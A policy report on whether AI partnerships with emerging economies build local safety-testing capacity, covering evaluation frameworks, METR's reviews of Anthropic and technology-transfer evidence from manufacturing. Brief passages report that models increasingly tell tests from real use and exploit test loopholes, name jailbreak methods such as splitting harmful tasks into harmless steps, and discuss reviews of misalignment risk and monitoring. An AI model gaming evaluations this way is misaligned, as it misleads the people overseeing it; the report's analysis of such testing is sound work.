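# AI partnerships between global firms and emerging economies: do they build local safety capacity or only local deployment?

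## What the partnerships are and what AI safety work consists of

Over the past decade, large AI and cloud companies, most of them American, have signed partnerships with governments, universities and domestic firms in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf. The companies typically provide models, computing power and training, while their partners provide users, staff, data and access to public services. Many of the agreements promise "capacity building" and "responsible AI", terms broad enough to cover both a short course on writing prompts and a national laboratory that tests models for dangerous behaviour. For safety, it matters whether the host country gains only the ability to use AI systems or also the ability to test them, judge them and act on the results.

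A health ministry that receives chatbot licences and a training course for its nurses may have the tool running in clinics within weeks. Another ministry might receive the same tool and also be able to test it. Its staff would write a few hundred questions about malaria and pregnancy in the languages patients speak, give them to the model, ask clinicians to mark the answers, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. If too many answers were dangerous, the ministry would keep the tool out of the clinics.

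Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has signed one agreement that is mainly about deployment and another that includes safety work. In February 2026 it agreed to give Rwanda's government developers access to Claude, with training and free usage credits. In an agreement with Australia, public by April 2026, it agreed to share its findings on new model capabilities and risks and to take part in joint safety evaluations with the country's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The company said this was similar to its arrangements with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. Australian research institutions also received credits worth AUD$3 million, so the safety work was in addition to the usual support. Unlike Rwanda, Australia already had an institute for the company to work with. Both announcements describe promises and do not show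 what followed.

### The main forms of partnership

Five kinds of partnership recur, and they differ in who owns what they create. In a company-owned research lab abroad, the firm supplies the money, equipment and research agenda, and the host country supplies scientists and the universities that train them. Google opened such a lab in Accra, Ghana, in 2019. In a joint foundation or centre, several partners share the costs and governance. For example, Kenya's government, the UN Development Programme and Microsoft set up a centre for digital and AI skills in Nairobi, one of the cases in *An Open Door*, a paper on AI in developing countries by the Washington think tank CSIS.

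A commercial venture with a national champion is mainly a business deal. A national champion is a domestic company that a government favours or partly owns and relies on most to pursue its goals in an industry. The foreign firm contributes technology and often capital, while the champion contributes capital, customers and political backing. Microsoft and G42, an AI group from Abu Dhabi, have also planned a $1 billion data-centre campus together in a third country, Kenya.

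Agreements with governments are usually memoranda of understanding, which are signed statements of intent that neither side can enforce. In a recent example, announced on 17 November 2026, OpenAI and Chile's science ministry agreed to explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, training civil servants and mentoring startups (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Neither side commits to invest or buy, and they will settle later what each provides. Kenya's joint declaration with Anthropic, from September 2026, is similarly open. It is a general framework under which individual ministries can develop their own programmes, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Kenya signed two AI cooperation papers in New York that week, and Diarra found no money attached to either (2026, *Kenya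 AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet*).

The fifth form is grants and provider credits. Credits give free or discounted use of a company's models or cloud, usually for a limited time. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation pledged $200 million over four years for health, education and other public goods. *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) reports that Anthropic's half consists of Claude credits and technical support, while the foundation gives grants and programme expertise. The split matters for safety work because a ministry can spend a grant on a tester's salary or its own computers, if the terms allow, but can spend credits only on the supplier's product.

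### Which countries count as emerging economies

In this report, "emerging economy" means a low- or middle-income country or a Gulf state. The United Arab Emirates, the most important Gulf case, is rich, but it is included because it depends on foreign firms for advanced AI and because its dealings with Microsoft are among the best documented anywhere. It also helps test whether poverty explains the lack of safety capacity in poor countries, since money is not the constraint in Abu Dhabi.

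Official lists offer some support for such a broad group. The UN's 2026 list of developing economies, as reproduced by the Digital Pathology Association, includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar alongside Nigeria, Ghana and Brazil. Chile is also on the list and is included here on the same basis as the Gulf states, although the World Bank classes it as high-income. The World Bank classes China as middle-income, but China builds its own advanced models and appears here mainly as a rival supplier.

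### What safety work consists of

AI safety work starts with evaluation, which Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define as empirical testing that establishes what an AI system can do, how safe it is and what risks it carries. A common instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks make models comparable, but they catch only the failures their designers thought to look for. Joshi (2024), in *'AI for Good' Partnerships Can Make AI Better*, gives an example from Kenya. Developers had trained a cattle-weight model on large Western breeds, and it classed lean indigenous cows as undernourished. Herders lost trust in the tools. A trial on local animals before release would probably have exposed the error, and it would have required access to Kenyan cows and people who know them more than large amounts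 of computing power.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. A tester might pose as a fraudster, rephrase a request that the model has refused, or break a harmful task into steps that look harmless on their own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the last two methods still sometimes worked as of February 2026. It also found that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the test. Good scores on any test before release are therefore weaker evidence of safe behaviour in real use than they appear.

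Safeguards are measures that keep a system from doing harm. Developers remove dangerous material from training data, train models to refuse certain requests, and filter inputs and outputs. None of these is reliable in every setting, so developers combine several. Whoever deploys the model can add more. For example, a ministry might limit a chatbot to questions about vaccination and have it pass emergencies to a nurse.

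After a system is released, safety work turns to monitoring its use for misuse and failure. When monitoring or a complaint reveals a problem, incident response begins. Someone has to find the cause, limit the damage, inform the people affected and the authorities, and change the system so that the failure does not recur. A few places, including California and the European Union, are starting to legally require reporting of serious incidents. Governments elsewhere often know little, and Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test and monitor their systems.

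The last element is the decision to release, restrict or withdraw a model. Many large developers commit in advance to a frontier safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. G42 has such a framework, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta ruled out releasing a model that reaches its "high" risk level, and OpenAI committed to halting development of a model that reaches its "critical" level until safeguards met a set standard. These rules are mostly voluntary, and outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow them.

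The frameworks concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A model can be judged acceptable on all of these and still give poor advice in Kinyarwanda. So the host government has its own, smaller release decision about whether to use the system in a clinic or a tax office and when to withdraw it. If it does no testing, it has to rely largely on what the developer tells it. That information usually comes from the model card, a document that accompanies a new model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies model cards as the main way to disclose a model's limitations and safety tests.

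### API access and open weights

How much an outsider can test depends on the kind of access they have. Most of the partnerships offer a model through an application programming interface, or API. The model runs on its owner's servers, the user sends text and receives text back, and the owner can change the model, retire it or end the service. This access is enough for many useful tests, such as comparing answers across languages, measuring error rates on medical questions or trying to get the model to help with a scam.

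Other tests are impossible through an ordinary API, which doesn't let evaluators inspect the model's internal computations, remove its safeguards to see what it would do without them, or rerun an old test on a version that the owner has retired. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on audits, conclude that evaluators who depend on this kind of access cannot rigorously test many properties that matter for safety, however much freedom they have in designing the test. AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluation, sets unrestricted questioning of the model as the minimum and access to its internals as the ideal. Researchers who probe a model also risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Developers decide which testers get deeper or earlier access, which Anthropic says it grants to some safety institutes.

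An open-weight model removes most of these limits. The weights are the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, and once a developer publishes them, others can download, run and alter the model on machines of their own. A tester can then look inside it, remove its safeguards and repeat the same test years later without asking anybody. The cost is that a criminal can remove the safeguards too, and the developer cannot call the files back. Testers also need hardware. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. And the most advanced models tend to stay closed, because, as CSIS points out, developers have a financial incentive to keep them private. (Meta, which has released open models of its own, paid for the CSIS paper, and the paper favours openness.)

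### What companies, governments and critics expect

The companies describe their aim as wide and responsible use. Elizabeth Kelly, who runs the Anthropic team responsible for the Rwandan agreement, spoke of AI that teachers, health workers and public servants can use "safely and independently". OpenAI presented its Chilean partnership as support for responsible adoption, civil servants' skills and local startups. In these descriptions, safety mainly concerns how people use the product. A US export programme for American AI backs the Chilean agreement, and Washington has its own aims. Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, contrasts American plans, which treat AI as a contest for global leadership, with African governments' plans, which treat it as a tool of social and economic development.

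Host governments ask for local skills and control as well as access to AI. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation wrote of "strong country ownership, skills development, and responsible deployment" in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, expects the Anthropic declaration to help the country "build local AI expertise" and keep control of its data. The declaration goes further than Rwanda's published terms. It lists "AI safety and evaluation" among the areas of cooperation, and Capital FM Kenya reported that it recognises a need to strengthen African capacity to develop, evaluate and govern advanced AI. Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* reports that Kenyan participants in talks with several global AI firms also stressed local technical capacity and safety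 in the design of systems. These statements have no budget behind them, so it is hard to tell what they will lead to.

The critics mostly fear dependence, though they want different things done about it. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, told Harris (*Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future*, 2026) that the Rwandan deal is about adoption "rather than building local capacity", and would prefer investment in local computing and systems that governments run themselves. *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?* (Sofi, 2026) objects that no outside body had to review the terms before public institutions began to build their work around one company's model. George compares credits to tied aid, which recipients had to spend on the donor's goods, and asks for terms that let a ministry leave. The worry has a precedent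 in Rwanda, where the British company Babylon took on many primary health services in 2020 and ran into financial trouble three years later. Chatham House's *The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart* (2024) draws on that case to argue for "digital self-determination".

The partnerships also have defenders outside the companies. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Harris that access to the latest models is itself a step in building African capacity. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that indebted governments have little room for costly AI industrial policy, and that adopting the technology is the opportunity within their reach. This fiscal argument is a serious objection to Alayande's programme of local infrastructure, but a much weaker one to George's exit terms or Sofi's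 outside review, which cost little by comparison.

But a country could win all of that and still be unable to tell whether a model is safe. Of these critics, Joshi comes closest to addressing testing. She complains that partnerships tend to stop at a one-time gift of credits, when the organisations that deploy the models could be continuously testing and red-teaming them and reporting what they find to the developer. She had charities and other social organisations in mind, but a health ministry with credits and no test questions of its own is in much the same position.

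## What it means for a country to have AI safety capacity

A country has AI safety capacity when people in it can test how an AI system may cause harm, repeat the test without anyone's permission, and act on the result. Much of what partnerships teach falls short of this but still has value, so it helps to divide capacity into five levels: operating a system, adapting it, contributing content to tests that others run, designing and running one's own tests, and acting on the results. The first two levels are deployment capacity, and the last two are safety capacity. Contributing content lies in between because it is safety work, but someone else has the final say over it.

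### One chatbot at five levels

Suppose a health ministry buys access to a foreign chatbot to triage patients. Patients text their symptoms to the chatbot, which tells them whether to stay at home, visit a clinic within a few days or go to hospital at once.

To operate the chatbot, the ministry needs technicians to manage the accounts and trainers to show nurses how to use it. If it breaks down, they call the supplier. To adapt it, the ministry needs programmers to load the national treatment guidelines and instruct it to ask about pregnancy before recommending a medicine. The chatbot now suits the country better, but nobody has measured how often it sends a dangerously ill patient home.

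A foreign safety institute then invites the ministry to join a test of medical chatbots in several languages. The ministry's doctors write case descriptions in the local language and mark the answers. They learn how such a test works and catch mistakes that the organisers would have missed. But the institute has already chosen which errors count as harmful, and it runs the models on its own computers and leads the analysis. When the supplier changes the model six months later, the doctors cannot repeat the test.

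To build its own test, the ministry first decides which error matters most, for example missed emergencies. Doctors then collect 500 case descriptions from the country's clinics, 300 of them emergencies. Two doctors label each case independently, and a third settles disagreements. A programmer sends every case to the chatbot several times, because its answers to the same question can vary, and a statistician counts missed emergencies separately from needless trips to hospital. At five minutes a label, the first two doctors spend about 83 hours in total, so even a poor ministry can afford the labelling.

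The number of cases limits what the ministry can conclude. Even if the chatbot catches all 300 emergencies, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1%. (When a test finds no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of cases.) If 50,000 people a year text the service with an emergency, the chatbot could tell as many as 500 of them to wait.

To act on the results, the ministry should set a limit before the test and name the official who will decide. The official needs a contract that lets the ministry suspend the service without penalty, and nurses who can take over the messages. If private clinics use the same chatbot, a regulator also needs a law that covers them. Banning a chatbot without testing it shows only that a government has legal power.

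| Level | Staff | Access | Money | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Technicians, trainers | An account with the supplier | Licence fees or provider credits | Authority to buy the service and handle patient data |
| Adapting | Programmers, doctors who know the national guidelines | API access, including settings | Programmers' salaries | A contractual right to change the set-up |
| Contributing content | Doctors, translators | Model answers that the organiser supplies | Staff time, which the organiser may cover | An agreement on data and credit |
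| Designing and running tests | Doctors, a programmer, a statistician | Direct access to the model and notice of changes | A budget that outlasts one project | A right to test and publish without losing the account |
| Acting on results | An official who can decide, investigators | Incident records and, for some risks, the model's internals | The cost of a replacement service | Power to restrict or withdraw the system |

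Draft European Union rules show how much access to AI models the law can require. The EU's AI Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, the draft specifies that these means include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The group welcomed this because testing through an API is limited.

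### The PAAI framework

The five levels describe what a country can do but don't explain why it might contribute to other people's tests for years without running its own. Adan and colleagues at Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand and the Centre for AI Security and Access proposed a framework for that question in November 2026. They call it PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence.

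Power has two parts, design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what is tested, what counts as harm and how results are scored. Someone who sets those rules has more of it than someone who only supplies tasks or translations under them. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, money and model access that a test depends on. Under the coding scheme, evaluators hold it if they control these resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. A charitable grant therefore counts in full and provider credits only in part. This is generous to grants, since a foundation can decline to renew one, but a foundation usually has no product being tested.

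Access covers who is eligible to use a model, for how long, whether they can renew, what they may publish, and whether they run the model themselves or only receive its answers. Adequacy combines technical rigour with fit to the local setting. A triage test built from thousands of cases in American emergency rooms could be rigorous and still reveal little about how a model would perform in a rural clinic where malaria causes most fevers.

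The last dimension, independence, is whether evaluators can choose their targets without the provider's approval, publish freely, keep testing as new models appear, and try hard to break a model without risking their access to it. It is graded as none, minimal, partial or high. Naming evaluators as co-authors does not raise the grade.

There are four possible configurations, depending on who controls the design and the infrastructure. In *extractive collaboration*, outsiders control the infrastructure and all or part of the design, while local people supply data, labour or some of the tasks. The doctors who wrote cases for the foreign institute are an example, and Adan and colleagues put Kenya's AI Safety Institute in this category for its part in two international exercises. In *dependent innovation*, local people design the evaluation but rely on infrastructure that others control. A ministry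 that writes its own triage test and runs it on a supplier's free credits comes close to this.

Evaluators in *constrained independence* lead the design of the tests and control at least part of the infrastructure, but are held back mainly by a shortage of money or staff. In *execution without design*, an organisation can run models but uses tests that others designed, as the EU's AI Office did in one joint exercise. No African project was found in that position.

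The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Another year of computing time would help a team that already controls its own tests, but it would do little for doctors who have no say in what the test measures. The paper calls the doctors' problem a "control gap" that more resources on the same terms would not close.

### AEF-1 and the single evaluation

PAAI draws on AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations, for its standard of adequacy. The AI Evaluator Forum issued the current version in December 2025. AEF-1 calls for evaluators to have access to the model, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and freedom to decide the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results. It also calls for openness about methods.

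AEF-1 is a checklist for a single evaluation, and it assumes the evaluator already has access. PAAI concerns the step before that, which is whether evaluators can get adequate access through the arrangements open to them, on their own terms and over time. A ministry with six months of credits might meet every AEF-1 condition in a test in March and be unable to repeat it in October. Adan and colleagues add that organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting of such standards, so the standards may make assumptions that don't hold in poorer settings.

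AEF-1 has also drawn criticism for being too lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He also points out that evaluators may soften their findings to be invited back, which AEF-1 cannot prevent. These gaps could matter a lot in a small country, where the few people able to test a model may see the supplier or its local partner as their most likely next employer.

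### Company teams and state-owned developers

Some domestic companies, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi, have their own safety teams. Such a team may have skilled staff and complete access to the company's models, and it could score well on PAAI, which covers evaluators who assess their own models. The framework adds independence from the developer as a consideration only when the evaluator and developer are different organisations. But the health ministry cannot order the company's team to test the triage chatbot or to publish what it finds. The team adds to the country's supply of skilled people, whom a public body might hire or commission. It becomes national safety capacity only if a public body can direct its work or has a right to its results.

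A state-owned developer that tests its own model comes closer, because the government can give it orders and no foreign supplier can cut off its access to the model. But the same government wants the model to succeed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern. By that standard, the developer's tests are useful internal checks, but an outside team still needs to repeat them. The developer's staff could act as a third party when they test a foreign chatbot, although they would be judging a competitor.

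### METR and the limits of independence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, has far more expertise and access than a typical health ministry, but it still depends on the companies it assesses. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's own account of the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

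Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator with only the public version would have formed a better impression, so what the company chose to share affected the verdict even though it censored nothing.

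METR had also criticised the company in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research (METR, 2026). The terms have since changed. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. For the assessments that followed in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

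In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was heavily redacted. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other developers. Readers can see the main conclusions but have to take much of the evidence behind them on trust.

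In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR could not restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to the company to be independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also has only about 35 employees and accepts free use of models from AI companies, though not cash. Gyges gives less weight to Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement at any time. METR's critical findings are good evidence that it does not simply approve what it is shown, but Anthropic could still withdraw its access. The problem is not limited to METR. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies select.

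Adan and colleagues have applied PAAI to government institutes in rich countries but not yet to third-party evaluators there, such as METR. But by their definitions, METR's work on Anthropic looks like dependent innovation, because METR controls its analysis of material that Anthropic controls. If safety capacity required complete independence from the developer's goodwill, neither METR nor most countries would have it.

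A country's safety capacity is better judged separately for each question it wants to test. To learn whether a chatbot misses medical emergencies, a health ministry needs ordinary API access, its own test cases and a contract that protects its right to test. To learn whether a developer's internal monitoring works, the ministry would need access to the company's internal operations. A country can therefore have the capacity to test chatbots used in its clinics but lack the capacity to assess the risks that METR studies.

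### Is the link to infrastructure true by definition?

PAAI claims that independence follows infrastructure authority, and the main objection is that this claim is partly circular. PAAI defines independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, so an evaluator without secure computers or model access must score lower on independence. Any correlation the study finds between independence and infrastructure authority is therefore partly a result of the definition.

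Adan and colleagues concede that the link is "partly built into the definitions". They argue that the cases are still informative because design authority alone never raised an evaluator above partial independence. Because the sample includes only twelve African projects, they call this a documented pattern and make no statistical claim.

The reply is weaker than it looks because of how the study codes independence. Evaluators are rated partially independent if they control design and publication but depend on infrastructure that others can withdraw, and highly independent only if they also control execution. An evaluator with design authority alone could therefore never have scored above partial, whatever happened in practice. The definitions did not determine how often African evaluators would control both design and infrastructure, so the study's evidence on that stands whether or not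 one accepts its measure of independence.

A fairer test would measure freedom of judgement separately from control of resources. Researchers could check whether evaluators who rely on a company's credits publish fewer unfavourable results, or lose access after publishing them. METR's record suggests that an evaluator can judge freely without controlling its resources, at least if it is well known and its exclusion would attract attention. The authors accept that an evaluator may publish freely while relying on precarious infrastructure, but they count it as less than fully independent because oversight has to continue after the first report. In the triage case, a ministry that cannot rerun its test after the supplier changes the model no longer knows how many emergencies the chatbot misses.

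## When foreign partnerships and research labs have passed on skills

The ministry in the triage example needs a programmer, a statistician and doctors who know how to test a chatbot, and a foreign partner could help train them. Economists have long studied whether foreign companies provide this kind of technology transfer, in which one organisation passes knowledge and skills to another so that the receiver can do the work itself. Much of their evidence comes from factories, where local firms often learned from foreign ones, although this could take years and usually depended on close contact.

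### How knowledge moves

Skills pass between firms most directly through hiring. An engineer who has spent five years at a foreign company knows how it checks its work and which shortcuts fail, and takes that knowledge to the next employer. Engineers from two firms who solve problems together can learn much the same things without changing jobs. Local firms can also copy what they see, for example by taking a rival's product apart.

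Multinationals can pass skills on to their local suppliers. Javorcik's *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms* describes a Czech maker of aluminium castings that won its first contract with a multinational. For an extended period, the customer's staff visited for two days a month to work on quality control. The Czech firm then used the improved methods on production lines that served other customers, and made fewer defective parts. In Latvia, a third of the firms that supplied multinationals said in a World Bank survey that they had received assistance from these customers.

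A contract or law can also require foreign companies to teach, but a general promise may achieve little. China's first car joint ventures, in the 1980s, mostly assembled kits of imported parts, and the Chinese partners learned little. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) describes how the government tightened the terms in 1994. It banned kit assembly, required research centres and local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50%. An AI partnership resembles kit assembly if local programmers only connect a ministry's website to a foreign model. They learn to fit the parts together, but the most important part, the model, is designed and tested elsewhere.

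Foreign companies gain when their suppliers improve but lose when their competitors do. According to Javorcik, they try to keep knowledge from leaking to competitors by using patents and secrecy, paying wages high enough to keep staff, and favoring countries whose firms are unlikely to be able to copy them.

### Absorptive capacity

Two organisations can gain very different amounts from the same training. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge, and cited a study in which students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who learned LISP as their first programming language.

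They think brief exposure is not enough, citing learning experiments which suggest that people who stop practising one kind of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next. By that reasoning, a two-day workshop on red teaming would teach most participants the terms but little else. To learn the skill, they would need to test several systems, make mistakes and review the results with someone more experienced.

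An organisation also needs more than one knowledgeable person. Cohen and Levinthal use the term "gatekeepers" for people who bring in outside knowledge and translate it for their colleagues, and warn that gatekeepers achieve little if those colleagues lack the background to understand them. If a ministry sends one official abroad to learn about AI evaluation, but none of the official's colleagues can read a table of error rates, the official's reports will probably change nothing, and the ministry will lose the knowledge when the official leaves.

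The theory also predicts that a firm that does not invest in a field early may later fail to see which new developments matter, and so continue not to invest. Firms build absorptive capacity by doing research, making products themselves or paying for advanced training. Buying a finished service builds the least, because the supplier does the work the buyer would have learned from.

Foreign companies tend to choose partners that already have this capacity. *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2019) found that the Chinese firms most likely to become joint-venture partners were already larger, more productive and more inventive. A study that simply compares partners with other firms will therefore overstate the benefits of partnerships. Likewise, if Australia's AI Safety Institute does good work with Anthropic, some of that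 success will come from skills Australia had before the partnership.

### Factories in Venezuela and Lithuania

Venezuelan data contradicted the belief, which had long led governments to court foreign investors, that skills would spread by themselves to the rest of the industry. Aitken and Harrison (1994), in *Do domestic firms benefit from foreign direct investment*, followed more than 4,000 firms from 1975 to 1989. A later version, *Do Domestic Firms Benefit from Direct Foreign Investment* (Harrison and Aitken, 1999), reported that plants with more foreign ownership tended to be more productive, though this held up only for small enterprises. Plants without foreign owners became less productive as foreign investment grew. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and joint ventures seemed to capture all the gains.

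Competition may explain the losses. When a foreign rival takes some of a local factory's customers, the factory makes fewer goods but has to pay for the same buildings and machines, so its measured productivity falls. Its workers may still have learned something from the rival. The Venezuelan result therefore shows only that any benefit from such learning was too small to make up for the lost business.

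Javorcik suspected that earlier researchers had studied the wrong firms, because a multinational guards its methods from rivals but has good reason to help its suppliers. She therefore tested whether Lithuanian manufacturers did better when the industries they sold to had more foreign ownership. Her data covered roughly 1,900 to 2,700 firms a year from 1996 to 2000. To illustrate her measure, she imagines that sugar makers sell half their output to jam producers, all of them domestic, and half to chocolate producers, where foreign firms account for half of production. The sugar industry's exposure to foreign customers is then ½ × 0 + ½ × ½, or 0.25.

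An increase of one standard deviation in this exposure was associated with a 15% rise in the output of each domestic firm in the supplying industry. Javorcik found no robust gain from foreign firms in the same industry. Suppliers benefited from projects with joint foreign and local ownership but not from wholly foreign ones, which probably bought less locally. In the Latvian survey, over half of the partly foreign firms bought their inputs in the country, but only 9% of the wholly foreign ones did. Her measure covers potential contact with foreign customers across an industry, so it cannot be used to determine which firms had a foreign client or what they learned.

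She also looked at local firms that buy from multinationals, and again found no robust gain. Most AI partnerships have this form, since the ministry buys or receives a model from the foreign company. Software is very different from Lithuanian manufacturing in the 1990s, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people who sell work to AI companies are better placed to learn than people who use the product. Doctors who write test cases for a developer, or a local firm that does red teaming under contract, have a customer who may send the work back until it is good enough. But, like the doctors who wrote cases for the foreign institute, they do not necessarily learn to design a test.

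### The dispute over China's car joint ventures

China's car industry offers the most detailed evidence, partly because foreign carmakers had to take a Chinese partner and partly because buyers rate cars on many separate qualities. Bai and colleagues used surveys of car owners from 2001 to 2014. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW, another Chinese firm, made fuel-efficient ones. If the ventures passed knowledge to their Chinese partners, Brilliance's own cars should have had relatively good engines and FAW's own cars relatively good fuel economy.

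Across the Chinese car industry, when a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some quality, the Chinese partner's own models in the same class scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models. Bai and colleagues found that shared locations, shared customers and the foreign brand's reputation did not explain the resemblance. It was strongest among partners that had been together for more than ten years.

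To estimate the size of this effect, they converted the resemblance into a number of defects. The partners' own models had 498 defects per 100 cars in 2001, while joint-venture models averaged 179 over the whole period. If learning from the ventures closed about 9.8% of that gap of 319, it removed 31 defects per 100 cars. The partners' models improved by 375 defects in all by 2014, so the ventures account for about 8.3% of the improvement, a modest result for a policy that lasted decades. This estimate excludes whatever the whole industry learned from foreign firms.

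Knowledge seems to have passed more through people than through documents. Of the workers on LinkedIn who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27% went to the venture's own partner, about three times the share expected by chance. Bai and colleagues estimate that these moves account for 34% of the learning and shared parts suppliers for 14%, although they caution that neither figure is proof of causation. Patents hardly mattered, as only 27 of the 10,626 patent transfers and licences in the car industry came from a joint venture.

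Howell (2018), in *Joint ventures and technology adoption*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about the same industry. She studied how carmakers responded when China introduced fuel economy standards, which forced them to upgrade their technology or make worse cars. Firms with joint ventures lowered the quality and price of their cars compared with other firms. She argues that these firms already earned money from the ventures' cars, and better models of their own would have taken sales from those cars.

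The two studies probably disagree mainly because they measure different things. Suppose a partner learns about engines from its foreign ally but spends less on engineering because the venture is profitable. Its own car then scores ten points lower on every quality except the engine, which scores five points lower. Howell would find a worse car. Bai and colleagues first subtract each model's overall quality, so they would find an engine that is good relative to the rest of the car, which looks like successful learning. Both findings would be correct. The 8.3% figure includes what the partners learned but not the effect of any cut in their own effort.

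Broader evidence leans towards some benefit. Jiang and colleagues examined all joint ventures in China between 1998 and 2007. The ventures were about 30% more productive than comparable Chinese firms, and their Chinese parents also outperformed similar firms without a venture, by a smaller margin. *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found gains for Chinese firms in industries with more joint ventures. Howell's warning still matters for AI partnerships with national champions. A champion that earns well from selling a foreign company's cloud services may have little reason to pay for tests that could embarrass its supplier.

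Shared ownership may also matter less than the Lithuanian study suggests. Jiang and colleagues found that wholly foreign firms in China spread about as much knowledge to the rest of the economy as joint ventures did. So a research lab wholly owned by a foreign company could still benefit its host country. The longest record of such a lab in AI comes from Beijing.

### Microsoft Research Asia

The lab, then called Microsoft Research, China, had five employees when Microsoft (1998) announced it, and planned to grow to 100. Its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, a specialist in speech recognition. By the lab's tenth anniversary, Microsoft counted 350 full-time staff there and as many interns. A senior director told Microsoft for the lab's twentieth anniversary that the company funded all the research itself, so scientists did not have to seek outside money or produce something for a product team within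 a year. They could publish their work and build academic reputations, which helped the lab recruit.

By 2023 more than 5,000 people had passed through the lab, according to MacroPolo (2023), a think tank that studied China's economy. MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China* (2019) lists Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and ByteDance's head of technology strategy among the alumni. Jiang Daxin, who runs the model developer StepFun, worked at the lab for more than 16 years, according to The Wire China. A former researcher from the lab also heads the state-controlled Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to The Washington Times (2025).

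The knowledge spread through published research. In 2015 four researchers at the lab published ResNet, a technique that made it practical to build neural networks with many more layers. The paper became the most-cited in any field over the following years. The team put it online immediately after winning an international image-recognition contest, and competitors quickly adopted the method, so Microsoft, which owned the lab, gained only a short lead.

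All four authors had studied at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and all four later left Microsoft. Three took their skills to Chinese companies. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun joined Megvii, an image-recognition company, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, which develops self-driving technology in Beijing. Kaiming He, the lead author, went to Facebook, a competitor in California.

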